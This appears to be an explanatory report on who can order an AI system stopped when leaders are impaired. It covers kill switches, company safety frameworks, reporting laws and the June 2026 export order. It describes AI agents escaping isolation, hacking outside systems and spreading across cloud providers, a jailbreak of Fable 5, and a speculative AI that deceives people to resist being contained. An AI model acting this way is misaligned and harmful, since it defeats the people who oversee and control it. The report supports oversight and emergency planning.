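# Who decides when an AI crisis coincides with impaired leadership

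## The decision, the deciders and what counts as impaired

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system is causing serious harm, or soon will, and people have only minutes or hours to stop it. Stopping it requires an order from someone with the authority to give it, such as an on-call engineer, a minister or a president. Constitutions, statutes and company rules deal separately with what happens when a person in high office falls ill or goes missing. Both issues arise when an emergency occurs while the person entitled to decide cannot do so properly. That person is an impaired leader, whether the cause is a coma, a long flight, a head injury or a blackmailer.

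The emergencies that most concern planners are losses of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines these as situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) counts only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that was still in committee in September, sets a much lower threshold. It would cover any large AI system that, outside structured testing, pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions without permission. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which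 a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so whoever decides how to respond will often first have to decide whether there is an emergency.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. At 02:00 on a Saturday, engineers at a developer, the company that built and runs an AI model, find that one of its AI agents has been opening accounts on outside machines. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. By 03:00 the engineers have stopped every copy on the company's own servers. Other copies are running at a cloud provider, a firm that rents out computing power, and the provider will not act without a government order. The engineers expect the agent to reach another provider by 08:00.

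The head of government fell at 23:00 on Friday. He is awake and confused, and he says he is fine. The minister responsible for AI emergencies is on a flight.

The decision window is the time between detecting an emergency and the point after which a decision no longer helps. Here it is six hours, and the developer's response has taken the first hour. The head of government had already been impaired for three hours when the window opened, and during that time nobody had any reason to ask who could order an AI system to stop.

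### What someone has to decide

Strong AI systems run across many computers, and there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Instead of the "kill switch" that politicians and journalists speak of, there is a range of actions that differ greatly in severity.

The mildest step is to throttle the system by slowing its responses, admitting fewer users or giving it less computing power. The developer can also disable a single capability, such as running code, and leave the rest working. Suspending a system cuts off some or all of its users, and shutting it down stops it from running. The American bill would have the homeland security secretary consider requiring companies to be capable of each of these steps, and of moving any operation that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. Controls on a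 single agent also vary in severity. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* distinguishes a session quarantine, which suspends one problematic task and leaves the agent running, from a hard stop, which ends the agent's server connections and revokes its access keys.

The developer controls these steps, which take place inside the model's own service. Other organisations control the steps outside it. A cloud provider can close the accounts through which an agent rents machines. The operator of a data centre, the building that houses the machines, can disconnect one chip or all of them. Network operators can block a single internet address or cut the links between many, and a grid operator can cut the electricity. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points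 out that each level has its own "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch there and may have had no part in developing the AI. The developer in the example has done what it can within its own systems. The cloud provider could stop the remaining copies but is waiting for somebody to tell it to.

How hard it is to shut down an AI system depends mostly on how far it has spread. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, on the local case: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer called doing the same on a global scale almost impossible. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) similarly write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that shutting down an AI confined to data centres is fairly straightforward, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread across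 personal computers. For that case, they suggest researching methods that include switching off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic-pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. The example's 08:00 deadline matters because one company can fix the problem until then, but afterwards there are two companies to persuade, and perhaps soon a third.

Stopping a system also does harm, and *AI Kill Switches* states as a general rule that the broader the intervention, the more collateral damage it may cause. When the US government told Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, the company cut off every customer, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients that the practical effect on business was broader than the directive's target.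 In CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, the executive Nadia Kadhim warned of possible consequences for European hospitals, energy providers and banks.

Gruetzemacher sorts the actions into three classes by how much disruption they would cause. Class 0 covers measures up to isolating a single data centre. Class 1 covers whole cloud regions and parts of the network. Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power, which he thinks would probably affect billions of people through the loss of medical, food and water supplies. Nobody has ever tried a Class 2 shutdown, so these are one researcher's judgements, but the ordering is hard to dispute. A stop can do great harm and still fail, because the AI may be only one part of what is going wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes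 stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. Other people and systems may already have acted on the AI's outputs, and some of them may depend on it to keep an essential service running.

So a useful order has to be specific. Feldgoise and colleagues list what its author needs to know: where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. In the example, most of the answers are available by 03:00. The copies are at one known provider. The least disruptive step is to suspend the accounts the agent opened there and disconnect the copies' machines from the internet, and the developer's engineers can check whether the agent's activity stops. This is a small order, well inside Class 0, but it still needs to come from someone whose word the provider will accept.

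Restarting is a separate decision. Gruetzemacher argues that relaxing the measures before removing the threat puts everyone back where they began, since a hostile system may have left dormant copies on other devices. He would first bring machines back in a restricted "safe mode" for diagnosis. A restart seldom has a deadline as firm as 08:00, so it can more often wait until a minister lands or a patient recovers. But if the shutdown has also stopped an essential service, each hour of waiting does damage too.

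### Who might decide

The people nearest the system usually act first. After models under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, OpenAI tightened its rules for staff. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the most severe alerts now page responders, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They can do this without a senior leader. But in most companies, a decision to withdraw a product from every paying customer would go to the chief executive.

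A government comes in when the company cannot or will not act, or when someone else controls the necessary switch. The American bill would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. In the European Union the power already exists and belongs to an institution, the European Commission, which has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Heads of government are the last to decide. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the President on how to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

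Gruetzemacher would tie the two scales together, so that each more severe step needs authorisation from a higher level, with Class 2 reserved for the highest political authority. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since somebody who answers to the public should make a decision that may kill people on a large scale. But it also makes the gravest actions the most dependent on one person's health. At the lowest level, a company with a rota can replace a sick engineer within minutes, while at the highest level there may be only one person who can authorise the action.

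### Five kinds of impairment

A leader who is under anaesthetic or in a coma cannot give orders or object to being replaced. Once other people know about the leader's condition, they rarely dispute it. Who takes over, how quickly and for how long are mostly legal questions.

A leader in perfect health can still be impaired by being unreachable. The minister in the example is unreachable only until his aircraft lands or someone gets a call through to it. Formally transferring his powers looks excessive for an absence of a few hours, but the decision may have to be made within those hours. An AI emergency can also make leaders unreachable, since an attack on communications, or a network shutdown that officials ordered themselves, may cut the lines they use to talk to one another.

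The third kind, awake but diminished, covers a person who can speak and sign but whose judgement is impaired by injury, illness, medication or extreme exhaustion. The head of government in the example belongs here. His condition is harder to handle than a coma because he can still issue instructions, which staff are used to obeying, and his state may change from hour to hour. He also denies that anything is wrong, so anyone who acts without him must first contradict him, quite possibly before a doctor has reached a conclusion.

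A conflicted leader is well and available but has a personal or institutional stake that conflicts with the right decision. Chief executives are the obvious example. "The incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch," Vermeer told Hall, because a shutdown hurts the competitive position and operations of the company that orders it. A stake can also favor a shutdown, as when a minister has reasons to want a particular company's product off the market. Procedures written for illness do not cover conflicted leaders, because they are not ill.

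The last kind is a leader who has been deceived or coerced. A deceived leader reasons soundly from false information, while a coerced leader knows the truth but acts against it under threat. In both cases the order comes from the right person through the right channel, so it may look normal to those who receive it. The AI system may itself be the deceiver. Gruetzemacher expects that a hostile system under containment might use deception or persuasion to resist eradication. The decision to restart is the one such a system would most want to influence.

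These kinds of impairment can overlap or follow one another. A leader with a concussion is easier to deceive, and one who is awake at midnight may be unconscious by 4 a.m.

### Two errors to balance

An arrangement for such a night can fail because nobody acts. The provider waits for an order, the officials wait for the minister, and 08:00 passes. It can also fail because the wrong person acts. A confused head of government might order the whole national network shut down, or forbid the small order that was needed. A deputy might take over from a leader who was capable, or an impostor might get a false order obeyed.

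Most ways of reducing one error increase the other. If two officials must agree, a single confused or dishonest one can do less damage, but one missing official can block everything. If ten people may each give the order alone, somebody will almost certainly be available, but any of the ten may be mistaken. Deciding what happens when nobody gives an order involves the same trade-off. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could require a regular message from the authorities and stop working without one. Nobody would need to be awake to stop a runaway system, but every chip that depended on the message would also stop if the officials who send it were all unable to act.

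The right balance between the risk that the wrong person acts and the risk that nobody does depends on the action. A provider that suspends a few accounts by mistake can quickly restore them, so it makes sense to accept a fair risk of the wrong person acting in order to be nearly sure that someone does. A mistaken national power cut may kill people, so preventing the wrong person from ordering one should take priority, even at some risk that nobody acts. Gruetzemacher mostly follows this reasoning. For fast accidents, he favours automatic stops that people can quickly reset, but he considers automatic stops generally unsuitable for Class 2 because of the harm a false alarm would do. Yet he also allows that if nobody can coordinate with the people who control the infrastructure, there may need to be a protocol that defaults to a Class 2 shutdown without further instructions. He does not say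 how long the silence would have to last, which would matter a great deal if the leader and the minister were only briefly unavailable.

Delay also changes the decision that has to be made. At 03:00 in the example, the order needed is narrow and reversible, and a fairly junior official could safely give it. If nobody does and the agent spreads to several providers, the remedies that still work are broader and more harmful. Under a scheme like Gruetzemacher's, they would also need approval from someone more senior, who here is the man who fell.

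## Who can stop an AI system inside the company

In the invented case, the developer's engineers stopped every copy on their own servers within an hour, without asking a minister for permission. Real emergencies will usually begin the same way, because the developer's staff see the logs first and control the switches, and a company needs no special legal power to turn off its own product. Who in the company may do this depends mostly on how much the shutdown would cost.

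Small, urgent stops are the job of the staff on duty, as under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI now sets for its responders. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes OpenAI's controls. The company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Monitoring software also halts the work automatically if it detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Most of the delay therefore comes from noticing the problem and deciding to act.

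The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked developers how they had prepared for that moment. The possible answers included a written emergency plan with a threshold for triggering it, a named incident commander, a duty roster covering every hour of the week, and a tested ability to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. A company with that tested ability could still miss the deadline in the example by six hours.

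For the costlier stops that go up to executives, the best public evidence of who decides comes from the companies' safety frameworks.

### Three safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for judging whether its models could cause a catastrophe and what precautions they need. Developers wrote these policies mainly for decisions they can schedule, such as whether to release a model.

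Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who implements the policy, approve each Risk Report, an assessment that the company publishes every three to six months. They also make the "ultimate determination" on any plans for development or deployment that follow from it. They inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect part of the board, only afterwards. The board and the trust must approve a report only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that competitors already pose.

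The policy does not assign the job of ordering a pause to any particular office. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that "we remain free" to pause development whenever the company thinks it appropriate, but this does not specify who would decide outside working hours. The earlier rule left less to discretion. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported one executive's reasoning that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

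That change matters when a leader is impaired. Under the old rule, people still had to judge whether a model had crossed the threshold, but once they decided it had, the rule determined what the company should do. A confused or reluctant chief executive could have carried on only by breaking a public promise. Now more depends on the judgement of whoever is in charge. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations defined by its competitors' progress. One is when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

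Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "the CEO or a person designated by them" decides whether to deploy a model and whether to accept the danger that remains. An expert Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive can decide without it, and the framework expressly rules out a "filibuster" by the group. The chief executive or the designated person also appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms, so the advisers may need to contradict the person who appointed them. The board can reverse a decision or impose a different one, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. If a severe danger develops quickly, the group can process the case urgently while its chair coordinates an immediate response with the chief executive. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI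 Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but was still applying it on 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI describes how it handles incidents in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. Response teams investigate and contain incidents under an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which sets out how to judge severity and notify the right colleagues. The framework identifies no office with the power to order a model shut down. An emergency plan that relies on a job title also needs updating whenever the company reorganises. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI maintains that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

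Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Under its current policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), "an appropriate corporate governance body" must approve a safety case before general release, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. A safety case is a documented argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. Google (2026) identifies a Launch Review forum that approves DeepMind's model releases, and an AGI Futures Council made up of senior managers and directors of the parent company, Alphabet. A critique of the policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls its governance section "thin" and faults it for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. A committee can still act when one member is ill, so it has less need of a named deputy. But a committee that approves releases at scheduled meetings may be slow to recall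 a model in the middle of the night, when most members are asleep.

### An absent or unfit chief executive

Neither Anthropic's policy nor the two OpenAI documents name a deputy for a chief executive who is absent or unfit. OpenAI comes closest, because its chief executive may designate somebody else to decide. When the chief executive is unconscious, this helps only if they have already chosen someone and the people who must obey that person know about it. A chief executive who is awake but confused could also designate the wrong person or cancel a sensible earlier choice.

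At Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Officer is the obvious substitute, but the policy leaves unclear whether either of the two officers may act without the other. This hardly matters for a release, because if both must approve it and one is missing, the release waits and the company loses some money. But if both must also approve a stop, a dangerous model keeps running while colleagues look for the missing officer.

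A company can avoid some of this by making a pause the default. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Under a strict version of that rule, a run would stop if nobody fit to approve the documents was available. OpenAI calls its proposals early guidelines and expects them to change. They concern training, and a default pause would be harder to apply to a model that hospitals and banks are already using.

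Under company law, a board of directors can appoint an acting chief executive, which works when the chief executive is in a coma for weeks. If there are only six hours to act, somebody would first have to reach enough directors in the middle of the night and convince them that the chief executive could not do the job. Companies may also keep private lists of who takes over. Such a list would help the staff who have it, but a cloud provider that gets a call from an unfamiliar vice-president could not check the caller's authority against it.

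The frameworks do more about conflicted executives. Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and if a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no such rule for reports about the chief executive. At OpenAI, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware requires directors to consider only the company's mission when making safety and security decisions. This is a useful check on a chief executive with a commercial reason to keep a model running, if the directors hear about the problem in time.

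Anthropic also recommends that, once AI can automate most research, developers restrict the ability of insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around internal rules on using the models. This would offer some protection if a chief executive were coerced. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone.

### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

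During internal security tests in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These are the main dates.

- 9 July: the models began the attack, according to a timeline in Fortune (2026) based on Hugging Face's account.
- 13 July: the attack ended.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it.
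- Later in July: OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were responsible. Tom's Hardware put the delay at ten days.
- By 31 July: OpenAI had found that the incident affected more outside organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).
- 18 August: OpenAI announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it had paused some of its frontier model runs.
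- 26 August: OpenAI published its fuller account and the 30-minute rule for responders.

The models took about 17,600 actions over those days, most of which failed. When Hugging Face's staff analysed the attack, they first asked two Anthropic models to read the logs. Both refused because the logs contained real attack commands, Tom's Hardware reported. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a model without that restriction from the Chinese company Z.ai. A company that plans to use AI in its emergency response should find out beforehand whether the model will refuse such requests.

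The attack lasted four days, long enough to find a substitute for a sick executive, so it tested how quickly people notice and report a problem more than who is entitled to stop it. The victim told the public about the attack before the developer did. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) on 24 July that OpenAI's board committee became involved afterwards, to oversee a review with outside advisers. The Preparedness Framework gives the committee that role. The lasting change, the 30-minute rule, was made below the board.

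### The Medicare breach

An earlier incident in Australia went unnoticed for much longer. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. At around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026, the agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

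OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it the next afternoon during a daily check. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

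If the agent had been doing serious damage, the time to act would have run out weeks before anyone with authority knew there was a decision to make. Even a perfectly healthy minister could not have acted in time. The email also shows that an urgent message does little good if it goes to the wrong address. A company that needs a government order overnight must know which official to call, and someone must answer that official's phone.

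By mid-September OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems, Ina Fried and Sam Sabin reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). The Australian government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including one to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also plans to create an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

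### Five days in November 2023

Outsiders knew who ran OpenAI during both 2026 incidents, but not in November 2023. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, the president, lost his place as chairman of the board and resigned the same day. By Monday the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board, and he was back in charge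 the next day, five days after his dismissal.

Nobody was ill, and the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman. It was always clear who was formally chief executive, but most of the people who would have had to carry out a difficult order rejected the board's choice. No AI emergency occurred in those five days. If one had, an engineer could still have stopped a single misbehaving program. Withdrawing ChatGPT from all its users would have been much harder, because Murati or Shear would have had to ask staff who wanted Altman back to obey. Microsoft, whose data centres ran the system, had just offered Altman a job.

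The crisis is therefore a reason not to rely on the board alone to deal with an impaired chief executive. Directors can replace an executive within hours, but staff and suppliers may take longer to accept the replacement. A dispute about fitness would probably be worse than one about candour if the chief executive were still giving instructions and insisting that nothing was wrong. Staff would be more likely to obey a substitute they already know, who has limited power to stop systems and no power to run the company.

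### Reporting laws and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. Both laws also require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks.

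These deadlines would have shortened some of the delays of 2026 if they had applied. OpenAI took 29 days to email the Australians after recording the Medicare breach, almost twice California's limit. But the Californian law covers only a narrow list of incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a report to California would not by itself have informed the Australian government. The deadlines also would not help someone who has six hours to stop an agent, and they apply only after somebody at the company has recognised the incident.

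The White House has obtained promises about internal oversight from six companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 and accepted its first deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Hamza Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) reports that by 31 December each must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies accepted January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*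 (2026), and Faisal notes that it carries no penalties for missing the 31 December deadline.

None of these duties expressly covers an impaired executive. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its internal governance and how it responds to critical incidents, but not to name the person who may stop a model, or a deputy. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with that law, names neither. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act addresses whether a company can shut a system down, not who gives the order when the chief executive cannot. On their first visit, the outside auditors could ask who would give that order. The January control standards would be a natural place to require an officer on duty at all hours with written authority to stop a system, and a named substitute who can act without waiting for the chief executive to appoint one.

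## Who in government can order a shutdown today

The company that built an AI model can turn it off, but a government official needs legal authority to order a shutdown, and no US statute expressly gives anyone that authority. When the US government wanted to restrict two models in June 2026, it used an export law.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both built on the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations for defensive work and released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way round those safeguards.

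Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. The government learned of it almost by chance, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

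Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get the company to withdraw its newest model. A source at Anthropic said that the company was given 90 minutes, in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time, to take both models down, with no explanation of the threat. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

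The company disagreed with the order but obeyed it, and the shutdown came a little over four and a half hours after the letter. In the hypothetical case, an official who signed an order at 03:00 would have five hours, and the order would go to a cloud provider that had no part in building the agent.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was briefly unreachable that afternoon. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) gives two accounts. Administration officials said that they had tried to call him and heard that he was at a wellness retreat, which the company called "absolutely false". A person close to Anthropic said that officials first asked for him around noon, were offered other senior leaders in the meantime, and had him on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes. Even by that person's account, the wait was nearly as long as the deadline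 that officials then set, and offering other leaders helps only if the caller is willing to settle the matter with them.

Lutnick signed the letter, but President Trump had ordered the block, according to Reuters in *Trump tells Axios he no longer views Anthropic as national security threat* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had to review it. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call."

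### The evidence and the charge of retaliation

The letter did not give details of the danger. Anthropic said on the night of the order that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the directive. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later described how Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one.

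The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the danger. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of the department handles such assessments.

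The case that the June order was retaliation begins earlier in the year, with a contract dispute. Anthropic had refused terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February and March the administration designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. A federal judge ruled in August that these measures were "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that "the record is slim" for the government's justification. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order as proof that the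 Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. He said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the administration had acted reluctantly. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior White House officials also called the controls a last resort. Asked why the government singled out one company, an administration official said that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level of capability. Anthropic's tests do not fully rebut this, because they show that the reported jailbreak unlocked nothing special, while the official was talking about what the underlying model could do if somebody found a better jailbreak.

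The August ruling concerns different measures under different laws, so it cannot show why Lutnick acted. The number of companies that called and the speed with which the government later settled suggest a real security worry. Hegseth's comment and the months of hostility suggest that the government was receptive to it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, thinks an observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor, but argues that even a sound technical case needed a structured process. His point about process matters more for emergency planning, because a secretary with a grudge could have sent the same letter, and Anthropic would have had the same reasons to obey it that night.

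### The legal dispute

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. These notices take effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but applying one to all of a model's foreign users was new. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the order unprecedented.

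The letter relied on two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One is a regulation on exports that help the military intelligence services of listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither obviously supports a ban that covers a Canadian nurse or a German bank, and the letter did not specify any military-intelligence use.

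A more basic problem is whether using an AI model counts as an export at all. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and let anyone with enough computing power run a copy, stay on the company's servers. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

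The government has two replies. The first is that access may leak the technology, because foreign laboratories can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay casts doubt on this, because the rules exclude compiled software from deemed exports even though people can laboriously recover source code from it. The second reply is that some answers might be controlled technology if they contain information necessary for developing, say, equipment for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but notes that a ban on all access would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters worked, which was in dispute. He adds that the House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary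 if the law already covered it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had skipped a consultation process that the 2018 act requires, and who in the administration could decide to restore access. Representative Sam Liccardo's office published the letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued to overturn the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance.

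None of this delayed the shutdown. Anthropic complied within hours and argued afterwards, as most companies facing criminal penalties probably would. An order based on doubtful legal authority can therefore work quite well for one night. It is less reliable if the recipient has deeper objections or its lawyers advise waiting for a judge.

Lifting the order took much longer than imposing it. The licence requirement applied "until further notice", so it would not lapse by itself. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small program that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of attempts. On 26 June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, citing his department's evaluation of the remaining risks, according to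 Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

### Which American powers need the president

If the president is unconscious, a lawyer first has to know whose signature a power requires. Four existing laws might apply to an AI emergency, and they depend on the president to very different degrees.

Export control law depends least on the president. Under the 2018 act, the commerce secretary carries it out on the president's behalf, and Kessler confirmed in testimony that an "is informed" notice does not need formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy Departments. So a commerce secretary could lawfully send one while the president was in surgery. But the notice only restricts who may receive a technology, and both models went offline in June only because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans.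 In the invented case, the agent has no customers and runs on rented machines, so it is hard to see which export the cloud provider would have to stop.

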